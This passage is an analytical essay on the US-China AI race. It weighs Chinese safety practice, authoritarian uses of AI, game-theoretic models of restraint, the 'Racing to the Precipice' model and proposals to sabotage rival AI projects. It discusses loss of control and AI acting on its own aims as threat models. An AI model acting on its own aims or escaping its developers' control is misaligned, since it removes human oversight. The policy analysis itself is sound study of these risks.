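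Chip shortages also encourage open release. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. More people could then use the model without adding to the load on Moonshot's computers, but the company would give up control over it.

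Publishing weights also helps a company that is behind attract developers who might otherwise pay for a better American model. Baidu pursued a closed strategy before it began publishing the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The state benefits too, because open models bring more users to Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards abroad, as Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains.

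Competition gives companies another reason to cut corners. If Chinese companies are level with American ones or close behind, Anthropic expects firms in both countries to release models faster and skip prudent tests, and both governments to hesitate to regulate. It proposes a larger American lead as the remedy. That might relieve the pressure on American companies, but Chinese companies would then be further behind and probably shorter of chips, so they could feel even more pressure to hurry.

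Each cause implies something different about what American racing would do and what would happen if China took the lead:

| Cause of weak practice | Effect of faster American progress or tighter chip controls | If China took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders do not care | Little change | Weak practice would persist |
| Too few chips | Tighter controls would make it worse | The shortage would probably have eased |
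| Pressure to catch up | Probably worse | Pressure to stay ahead would replace it |
| Commercial reliance on open weights | Reliance would probably grow | Companies would have more reason to keep models closed |

The carelessness premise is about a world in which China leads, but three of these four causes come largely from China being behind. Today's practices are a poor guide to a Chinese-led project if those three causes explain most of the gap, and a good one if the leadership's attitude explains it.

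Recent events give some support to the first view. Moonshot and DeepSeek both announced restrictions in the past few months as Chinese models drew closer to the best American ones, which is what we would expect if companies take more care once their models become powerful. The evidence is thin, because the companies may be responding to regulators or foreign customers, and DeepSeek has not yet had to apply its new policy to an L3 model.

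Even if catching up makes Chinese companies more careful, the transition could be dangerous. China would have to draw level before taking the lead, and the pressure on both sides would be greatest at that point. Chinese companies might also keep habits they formed while behind, such as testing products only after launch.

Chip controls could still be justified, because a weak model with poor safeguards may do less harm than a strong one with good safeguards. Denying China chips could therefore reduce the total danger even while making Chinese safety practices worse. The argument for going as fast as possible is weaker, because racing may be causing some of the Chinese carelessness that its supporters cite.

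### If Beijing's leaders are worried

If Xi and the people around him feared catastrophe as much as Amodei does, they could use the power that took Alibaba's agents offline to require tests for dangerous abilities, halt risky training or stop companies from publishing weights. Most of the evidence for the carelessness premise concerns misuse of published models, and worried leaders could do a lot about that misuse with a single order. If China took the lead, it would also have commercial and military reasons to keep its best models closed.

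A Chinese-led project could be more dangerous even if China's leaders feared losing control of AI, because fear alone wouldn't tell them how to make a powerful system safe. American companies have published more than Chinese ones about how they test for dangerous behaviour, and outsiders have had more opportunity to criticise them. Chinese leaders might also hear about problems later than their American counterparts. Engineers and local officials have reasons to hide failures from their superiors in any country, but China's censored press is less likely to expose those failures.

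That leaves the weaker premise that a Chinese-led project would probably be somewhat more dangerous than an American one working at the same speed. The difference would come from inexperience and secrecy, and Chinese companies could reduce it by learning from published American research. But racing means the American project moves faster than it would if safety were the only concern, which may cancel some or all of its safety advantage.

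The case for racing depends on how much more dangerous a Chinese-led project would be. In the worked calculation, which uses invented numbers, someone who found a Chinese lead tolerable should race only if that lead carried more than a 40% risk of catastrophe. A reckless Chinese project could easily exceed that threshold, but a frightened but inexperienced one might not. Published tests of Chinese models provide too little evidence about loss of control to show whether China's project would exceed the threshold.

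## Authoritarian control of AI as a reason that needs no indifference

Even if Chinese developers proved as careful as American ones, many Americans would still fear what the Chinese Communist Party might do with AI that worked exactly as intended, so authoritarian control would remain a reason to race.

One of the fullest versions comes from Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January, eight months before he called for pacing. In it he gives his "country of geniuses" a population of 50 million and asks what would happen if one government owned it. His argument has four steps:

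1. Repression has always needed large numbers of people to carry it out.
2. AI can do their work instead.
3. A country that leads in AI gains a military advantage over others.
4. That advantage may become permanent.

### Repression without enforcers

A dictator needs police officers, informers, censors and soldiers to read people's letters and arrest those who complain, and some of them will refuse an order or warn a neighbour. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Amodei argues that an autocracy can only be as cruel as its enforcers are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit.

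He worries most about four uses of AI:

- Surveillance: AI could break into computer systems, make sense of billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.
- Propaganda: An AI agent that had known someone for years could gradually reshape all their opinions.
- Weapons: Swarms of armed drones could defeat foreign armies and also follow every citizen around.
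- Strategy: AI could advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and how to get the most out of the other three.

Anthropic's main evidence is Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government has repressed the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. State security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, which Anthropic says made repression possible on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) similarly argues that AI surveillance lets the Party control China's 1.4 billion people at a scale no human bureaucracy could match.

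Xinjiang is good evidence that the Party will use AI for repression, but weaker evidence that AI can replace the people who carry it out, because the campaign there also relied on mass police recruitment and guards for a large network of camps. The technology helped officers decide whom to question and detain, but it could not have continued the campaign if they had refused. The claim that AI can replace them is therefore a prediction, and no state has yet shown that it can be done.

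### From a lead in AI to lasting dominance

The third step extends the danger beyond China's borders. According to Anthropic, strategists in the Chinese military want to build AI into all its forces to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. The Chinese military is already buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic also says that AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI could turn into a lead in other military technologies.

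Amodei thinks a country without powerful AI would be as helpless against a country with it as mice are against humans. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. The stronger side might use AI to find the other's missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate them, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. It might also take over the other country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that nuclear retaliation never seemed justified. Amodei admits that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

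Aschenbrenner goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superhuman hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's military, along with new weapons a thousand times more destructive than today's. He also expects robot factories to multiply so fast that within a decade the leading country's economy would dwarf its rivals'.

In the fourth step, "permanent" can mean two things. A country's lead might become permanent because each generation of AI helps design the next, so the leader keeps pulling away. A government's hold on its own people might become permanent because they would have no powerful AI to resist it with. The second can happen without the first. Amodei warns that the world could split into equally strong autocratic blocs that could not conquer each other or be overthrown by their own people.

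### If the Party masters safety

None of these steps assumes that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic AI risk. Leaders who were terrified of losing control of AI could still use it to find dissidents, and would have good reason to want drones that reliably obeyed them.

Fear of AI might weaken the authoritarian-control premise, though, by limiting how China's leaders used the technology. Until rulers can trust AI to obey, giving it command of the police or the army endangers them. A frightened Party would probably keep people in charge of the most sensitive work, and their reluctance would still limit repression to some extent. If the Party's engineers then learned to make AI reliably obedient, it could do without those people. Success at AI safety could therefore strengthen the premise.

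Chinese regulation already combines control of AI systems with political control. Remler notes that the rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that subverts state power. They also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. He concludes that this system is a tool of political control rather than of safety in the Western sense. That is too sweeping, since Chinese testers have also begun to examine frontier risks. But safety and political control do overlap, because methods that make a model follow its makers' intentions can also make it refuse to help their critics.

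Reliable AI would also make catastrophe less likely, which counts in favour of a Chinese lead. In the worked calculation, a careless but tolerable Chinese lead had an expected worth of 0.20. If mastering safety cut its risk of catastrophe from 60% to 10%, a Chinese lead would become less attractive overall only if the worth of a lead without catastrophe fell from 0.5 to less than about 0.22. More obedient AI would have to make Party rule less than half as good as before.

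### Which dangers depend on a Chinese lead

The Party doesn't need the world's best AI to repress people in China. A system that is a few months behind the American frontier could read private messages nearly as well, and Amodei thinks an AI-enabled totalitarian state may be the default outcome there. The dangers he and Anthropic describe therefore differ in how much they depend on which country is ahead:

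| Danger | Must China lead in AI? | Would faster American development prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated repression inside China | No | Not by itself |
| Chinese technology helping other autocrats | No, if it is cheap and good enough | Not by itself |
| China coercing or defeating democracies | Probably, and by enough to overcome their defences | Possibly |

Anthropic's own bad scenario for 2028 supports the first two rows. In that scenario, Chinese models are still slightly behind American ones, but the Chinese state puts them to use faster and sells cheap systems around the world.

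An American lead would protect Chinese citizens only if the United States used it to change how China governs itself. Amodei hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. Beijing would probably see that as a threat to its rule. Americans fear a Chinese lead partly because it would make the Party too strong for outsiders to remove, which is a different concern from the Party ruling over Americans.

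Concern about repression inside China supports export controls more than it supports faster American AI development. Denying the Party chips directly reduces how much AI it can run, while better American models don't stop it from using Chinese ones.

### Turning a better model into military power

Bauschard's question about what China would lead in applies most directly to the third step. Before accepting that a lead is dangerous, he wants evidence that the advantage works outside benchmarks, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, is available at scale and would outlast the next model release. Anthropic partly answers him by claiming that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

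The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics. He notes that Anthropic supports its claim by citing a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks, but he thinks people have overhyped the role of AI in drones. He also doubts that China would be especially quick to adopt AI. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology and staff efficiently between civilian industry and the military.

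American forces also face delays. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says certifying a model for national security work can take more than a year. He cites reports that planners of recent American operations in Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Unlike Ding, he thinks Chinese agencies can adopt new models faster. Whichever is right, a three-month lead could disappear before either military made much use of it.

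Cyberattack is the strongest counterexample, because a new hacking tool can be used without building a factory. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Party would have had first access and could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. Ding partly accepts this, since Chinese rules may require companies to share such discoveries with the government. But he finds the rules unclear, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

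One of Ding's readers fairly criticized him for not taking seriously the possibility of AI improving very fast. AI may be able to rewrite an army's software and design its next weapon, which electricity could not do. Ding does note that when OpenAI had AI write all the code for a product as an experiment, the team for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its output. But AI has become much more capable since then, so that experience may soon be a poor guide.

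The third step is therefore most convincing for hacking, where even a few months could matter. It is less convincing for drones and missiles, where China's manufacturing base gives it an advantage whether or not its models are the best.

### Whether a small lead can last

The fourth step depends on a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that racing advocates rely on the same idea under other names. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

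Graylin doubts that AI will give any country such an advantage. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and software is harder to protect than bomb material. He says that even a country with superintelligence might lose its advantage within weeks or months unless it was willing to launch an all-out attack before testing the system properly. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that the leader may not be able to keep the technology to itself unless its advantage is decisive at once.

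The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because even a short monopoly on a decisive weapon could be enough for a leader determined to exploit it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and a more ruthless American government might have used that time to force the Soviet Union to give up its own bomb programme.

Some people who want America to stay ahead reject the idea that the race has a finish line. Anthropic describes a continuing contest that neither side wins conclusively. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, by a contributor to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, compares the two countries to ships sailing towards an unknown destination, but says it is probably still better to arrive first.

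A small lead is most likely to last if AI can speed up its own development. If AI let the leader do research twice as fast as its rival, the leader would make as much progress in one year as the rival would in two. But the rival could catch up by stealing the leader's model or training its own on that model's answers. Chhabra told an interviewer that Anthropic was six to nine months ahead of Chinese models and might be about 18 months ahead if Chinese companies could not copy American models in this way (Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*).

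The best Chinese open-weight model is still only about three months behind, so there is little sign yet of a runaway lead. That could change if self-improvement became faster or American companies stopped the copying.

This uncertainty also affects the value of an American lead. A Chinese lead would be less frightening if American companies could quickly copy a Chinese breakthrough, but Chinese companies could probably copy American breakthroughs too. An advocate of racing who treats a Chinese lead as permanent and an American one as fragile has to explain why the two would differ. Better secrecy in China might be one explanation, but better American security would help close that gap without requiring faster AI development.

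### Repression at home and aggression abroad

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues, against Amodei, that a government can be brutal to its own people without wanting to conquer others. It considers authoritarianism an internal matter and holds that Americans deciding which countries to fear should ask how aggressive those countries are. By that measure, it finds the United States far more dangerous than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after the September 11 attacks, the capture of Venezuela's president and threats to seize Greenland.

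China's military record is more restrained than America's, though hardly peaceful. Since 1949 it has fought in Korea and clashed with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, but it has not fought a major war since 1979. It also has far fewer overseas bases than America.

However, China's past restraint may simply reflect weakness. In 1895 the United States had a small army and little presence outside the Americas, but within a few years it had taken the Philippines from Spain. China might also become more ambitious if AI gave it overwhelming power. This argument applies to democracies too, so anyone who uses it against China should also worry about what overwhelming power would do to the United States.

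Remler gives a more specific reason for concern, arguing that the Party's core interests are "inescapably global" even when its aims sound domestic. Taking control of Taiwan would require deterring or defeating American intervention. To protect its legitimacy at home, the Party tries to shape how the internet works abroad and to stop foreigners from undermining that legitimacy.

Taiwan is the best example, because Beijing openly claims the island and AI could make it easier to take by force. That would be a disaster for its people and could start a war between nuclear powers. But taking Taiwan would fall far short of the Party ruling the world, and evidence that China wants the island is not evidence that it would use AI to govern the United States.

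### How bad a Chinese-led future would be

The value of v, the worth of a safe Chinese lead, depends on what "Chinese-led" means. China might become the richest and most admired country, as the United States was for much of the twentieth century. It might coerce its neighbours but leave more distant countries alone. Or it might rule the whole world, either directly or through governments it forced to obey.

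Anthropic worries that a Chinese lead could strengthen repression around the world, and says that Chinese surveillance exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. ChinAI calls it "a big leap" to go from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression worldwide. It quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear with the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller see no reason to expect Chinese infrastructure to make free countries repressive.

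Anthropic and the scholars could both be right. A surveillance system may help a dictator who already wants to watch everyone, but make little difference in a country with independent courts. In that case, Chinese influence would mainly make life worse in existing autocracies. This is a serious harm, but preventing it would justify accepting much less risk of catastrophe than preventing world domination would.

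People also disagree about what life would be like under secure and lasting Party rule. An optimist could argue that the Party represses people because it is afraid of losing power. If AI made rebellion impossible, the Party's leaders might fear criticism less and allow more of it, and AI might also make almost everyone rich. Someone who cares only about welfare might then give v a fairly high value.

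History gives limited support to this hope, because autocrats who feel secure have rarely given up much control. Freedom to criticise a government is also worth less when it can't change anything. A pessimist could add that even a comfortable society might never correct its moral mistakes if nobody could replace its government, since campaigns against slavery and for women's rights often had to defeat the authorities of their day. For someone who cares about the very long term, this could be worse than the suffering of people alive today.

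Neither view depends on a claim about Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a democracy, so the pessimist's fear is about the Party's political system.

The case for a very low v is therefore strongest if a Chinese lead would bring permanent Chinese rule over much of the world, but that outcome has the least evidence behind it. Greater Chinese influence is more likely, but it would leave other countries with room to govern themselves. An argument for racing is mistaken if it combines the severity of permanent rule with the probability of greater influence.

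### The danger of unaccountable power in America

Amodei does not assume that democracies can be trusted with powerful AI. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, though he calls it "somewhat awkward" to include companies like his own.

Amodei's argument about human enforcers applies to the United States too. A president who wanted to turn the army on the public would normally need thousands of people to cooperate, and many of them might refuse. With an army of drones, a handful of people might be enough. Amodei also notes that some democratic safeguards are already eroding and that American law may not prevent new kinds of surveillance. For example, the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution,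 and AI could use the recordings to work out how loyal each citizen was.

He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely, and he wants strict oversight of autonomous weapons. But he thinks democracies must arm themselves with AI to resist autocracies. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies for this reason. Current Affairs objects that this gives enormous power to a government it considers more dangerous than China's.

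AI companies understand the models best, run the data centres and may be able to influence hundreds of millions of users. They lack a state's armed forces and legal authority, but Amodei warns that a company could use its products to manipulate its customers. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

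Government and companies can check each other, but a dispute in 2026 showed that the public may have little involvement. The White House banned foreign use of Anthropic's latest models, including by Anthropic employees who were not American citizens, and the company withdrew consumer access to them. According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026), Anthropic's sympathisers saw the ban as retaliation for its limits on military use of its models. Critics said the company was getting what it had asked for. On either account, a few officials and executives were deciding who could use some of the world's most powerful AI.

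The United States still has competitive elections, independent courts, a free press and several rival AI companies. These make it more likely that someone would expose an abuse of AI and that voters or judges could reverse it. China's one-party system provides no comparable way to remove the Party from power.

The worked calculation favored racing if China was careful about AI risk but would be very bad in charge. It assumed that a safe American lead was worth 1. Suppose instead that an American lead might end in a dictatorship as bad as a safe Chinese lead, which was worth 0.2. If that risk were the same whether America raced or slowed down, it would have to exceed 50% before slowing down became the better choice.

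But racing might make an American dictatorship more likely. A secret government project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected would put the best AI in the hands of a small group, and fear of China would give that group a reason to avoid oversight. If racing created this risk and slowing avoided it entirely, a chance of dictatorship just over 7% would make slowing better. Advocates of racing therefore need to explain how America would keep its safeguards during the race, since those safeguards are much of the reason to prefer an American lead.

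### The assumption that somebody is in control

The argument depends on the winning AI obeying someone. An AI that never refuses an order is useful to a dictator only if it also doesn't act on its own aims. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treats AI acting on its own aims and people using AI to seize power as separate dangers, and his section on seizing power is about AI that does what its owners want.

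The authoritarian-control premise therefore applies only to futures in which developers keep control of AI. If a Chinese-led project had a 60% chance of catastrophe, the Party could use its lead to dominate others in at most 40% of the cases where China came first. The same limit applies to an American lead, and in the worked calculation racing raised the risk of catastrophe under that lead from 10% to 30%. If the added risk came from loss of control, racing would make America more likely to keep the best AI out of the Party's hands but less likely to control that AI itself.

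## Why a Chinese leadership that fears catastrophe might still race

China's leaders face the same trade-off. Racing would make them more likely to own the best AI but less likely to control it. They could take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and race anyway, because people who fear a technology usually also fear who else might have it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard understood better than almost anyone what an atomic bomb would do. He still drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one and urged him to speed up American research, though Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb.

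### A game in which both governments want restraint

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. Both fear catastrophe enough to prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. The table shows how much China values each outcome, and the American values are symmetric.

| | United States restrains | United States races |
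|---|---|---|
| China restrains | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

Holding back while the United States does not is the worst outcome for China, because it would have to live with whatever the Americans built and have nothing comparable of its own.

Let p be the chance, in Beijing's view, that Washington restrains itself. The expected worth of each choice is then:

Restraining: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

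Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Suppose Beijing values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraining alone at 0. If it thinks Washington will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 2 + p, so restraint is better only if p is greater than two-thirds. At 60%, racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4, so Beijing races even though it would prefer that nobody did. If Washington has the same payoffs and the same doubts, it races too, and both get 2 instead of 4. Each government then sees the other racing and trusts it even less.

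Two-thirds is a lot of trust to place in an administration whose president and treasury secretary have both refused to slow down.

Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, and Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call it a trust dilemma. A small change in the payoffs turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because being the only country with advanced AI is so attractive. Beijing then does better by racing whatever the United States does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the United States races. Reassurance can't help, because Beijing would do better by racing even if it were certain of American restraint. Only penalties or rewards that change the payoffs could help.

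Fear can turn the second game back into the first. Suppose leaders in both countries become more afraid of an accident and take 2 points off every outcome in which either country races. Racing alone falls from 5 to 3, both racing from 2 to 0, and restraining alone from 0 to −2, while both restraining stays at 4. Restraint is again the better choice if p, the chance that the other side restrains, is above two-thirds. If they take off another 2 points, p need only be above two-fifths.

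More fear of this kind lowers the threshold further, but never to zero. A country that expects its rival to race still does 2 points better by racing too, because its own restraint would not remove the danger from its rival. Fear of American AI in particular can raise the threshold. If restraining alone is worth −4 in the first game instead of 0, Beijing needs to be 86% sure of American restraint.

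Beijing has a stronger case for restraint if two racing countries are much more dangerous than one. Suppose that in the first game both racing is worth 0, the same as restraining alone. Beijing would then lose nothing by holding back while America raced, and restraint would be the better choice if there were any chance that America would hold back too. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop alone if they think each additional reckless project adds danger, but not if they think the Americans will cause the catastrophe anyway.

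### "Racing to the Precipice"

Governments and companies also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this choice long before the United States and China were seriously competing. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Every team knows that carelessness can cause a disaster and counts a disaster as a loss.

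Each team is randomly assigned a level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Ability usually decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by choosing less safety when μ is small.

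A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity equals 1 − v in the worked calculation, so an American who values a safe Chinese lead at 0.2 has an enmity of 0.8.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anything about its own ability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing gains it s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

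se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ, which measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking in winning the race, is at least as large as the teams' enmity multiplied by the number of teams, they take every precaution. Otherwise they accept some risk. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 50%.

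Armstrong and colleagues then suppose that each team knows its own ability, or that every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cutting corners can win) | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 (ability usually wins) | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
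| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing neither team's ability is never more dangerous than knowing one or both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does one that knows its rival is close behind. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other, but this is a little too strong. In the second row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners helps a team win, the teams are safer when they know both abilities than when each knows only its own.

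The case in which everyone knows everyone's ability is probably the closest to the contest between America and China, since anyone can compare the scores of published models. Suppose the leading team is ahead in ability by Δ. The second team can overtake it only by being less safe by more than Δ. That is worth doing whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader can't be safer than that without giving its rival a reason to take that risk. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 12.5%. If enmity falls to 0.2, it rises to 50%.

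The information in the model is about ability, and nobody in it makes a promise that an inspector could check, so the model is not an argument against letting inspectors into data centres. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about ability can make it harder to build trust. They suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects.

Greater fear of catastrophe also reduces enmity in this model, because enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Suppose leaders on both sides value their own success at 1, the other side's at 0.2 and a disaster at 0, which gives an enmity of 0.8. If they come to value a disaster at −3 and nothing else changes, enmity falls to 0.2. With μ = 0.5 and full information, the chance of disaster then falls substantially, from 79% to 35%, but it remains high even though both governments greatly fear disaster.

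Other things would probably change too. A leader who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone usually also believes that it is extraordinarily powerful, so a rival controlling it looks worse. If the value placed on the other side's success fell from 0.2 to −2.2 at the same time, enmity would return to 0.8 and the teams would be no more careful than before.

### Why Beijing does not want to fall behind

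Chinese officials have described the stakes in terms that suggest high enmity. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" in the September essay that Cowhig translated. According to Jinrongjie's summary, Chen also wrote that whoever can use algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in war. His example was the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he said AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

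A minister who believes this has a strong reason to keep up with the United States, even if he worries about accidents. Seeing who was using AI in the war he described has probably given him another reason.

Chen's complaint about foreign monopoly shows he thinks that if China stays behind, it will depend on foreigners who could cut it off. He accused unnamed countries of using "national security" as a pretext to blacklist companies, restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, sees the same worry on both sides. She says in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) that each country wants to make sure the other can't hold a technological "chokepoint" over it.

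This is a fear of permanent second place, but a more ordinary one than Aschenbrenner's. Chen described chips, standards and blacklists, which China has already experienced, rather than a self-improving AI that would put the leader out of reach for ever. The fear is therefore easier to believe in than most predictions about superintelligence, and harder for an American promise to remove.

Chinese officials also have a doctrine that makes slowing down look dangerous in itself. In an earlier essay for the journal that published Chen's, the science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, endorsed the idea that "development is the greatest security". On this view, a country that stops developing becomes weak and can't protect itself. Yin also warned against suppressing innovation through improper governance. An official who proposed a slowdown for safety would therefore have to argue against a safety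 claim with much better standing in the Party than their own.

The doctrine that development brings security is understandable, since China's leaders learn at school about a century in which industrial powers invaded China after it had fallen behind them. But the doctrine works much better for steel or electricity than for a technology that might escape control, because developing that technology could create the danger China needs protection from.

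How much force that objection has in Beijing depends on how confident the leadership is that the state can control AI. The evidence is indirect. Chen proposes a system for preventing and controlling the six risks he identifies, and never suggests slowing AI's development. He also quotes Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance" of AI, which implies that the state can do both at once. Chen wants China to use its ability to mobilise the whole nation's resources.

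The Party has some grounds for confidence, since it kept control of the internet when many foreigners expected it to fail. But an AI system, unlike the internet, might have aims of its own and try to evade control. Chen also wrote that laws, ethical principles and governance often lag behind the technology, a point that China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) put in its subheading. A government can believe that its controls are inadequate today and still expect to fix them in time, and American companies say much the same about their own safety research.

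### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

China's commerce ministry had made its view of American motives clear before Amodei published his September essay. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on answers from someone else's model. The ministry replied the next day, and the Party journal's website, Qiushi Online, carried the reply for domestic readers.

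In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce says the US accusation has no basis in fact or law and defends distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accuses Washington of seeking "a monopoly on computing power" and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies. It also says that both countries should face the risks of AI responsibly, and that China would talk on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

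That statement was about copying models, not slowing down, so it can't show how the ministry would answer an offer of mutual restraint. It does show the resistance Amodei's proposal faced. Three days later, he called for slower progress in an essay that also called for continued chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Asked about the essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan reported. He called for everyone to work together. Guo did not deny that AI was dangerous or say whether China would slow down if America did.

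State media were much blunter. *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei was contradicting himself by wanting both to hold China back and to have its cooperation in slowing AI down.

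Xiang's objection is a good one. Amodei could answer that America can safely slow down only if the controls on China are in place. But a Chinese leader who accepted his plan would be agreeing to fall further behind during the years that Amodei considers most important. Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. In the two-player game, accepting the plan would be close to China restraining itself alone, the outcome worth 0.

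A few days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) questioned whether the Americans were sincere, arguing that a company that believed in slowing down would act accordingly. Anthropic was instead preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market and had agreed to buy large amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had endorsed the slowdown within days of releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

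Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term advantage into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University pointed out that established companies can afford more safety tests and audits, while those trying to catch up would struggle to pay for them. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a similar accusation from the American side.

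*Global Times* chose experts who agreed with its line, and Chinese companies would gain from discrediting the proposal. Its evidence of insincerity is mixed, since Anthropic did put off training its next model from November to January. Still, the suspicion could survive without propaganda, because the proposal came from a company that competes with Chinese ones and included measures to hold them back. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Qi that Americans always assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Zhou meant this as criticism of Washington, but a Chinese official who assumes that every American safety proposal is a trap may be making the same mistake.

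### Sabotage

A frightened government that does not trust its rival could, instead of racing or holding back, try to stop the rival by force or stealth. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state seems close to dominating the world through AI, others will sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter any country from trying to dominate, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war.

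Sabotage should appeal most to a country that is behind. America has about six times as much computing power as China, so Beijing might expect to lose a race and value it at only 0.5 rather than 2. A country that expects to lose gives up little by holding back, so in the two-player game Beijing would restrain itself if the chance of American restraint were above one-third. But if Beijing thinks America is certain to race, it can expect 0.5 from racing and 0 from restraint. A cyberattack that delayed the Americans by a year could easily look better than either.

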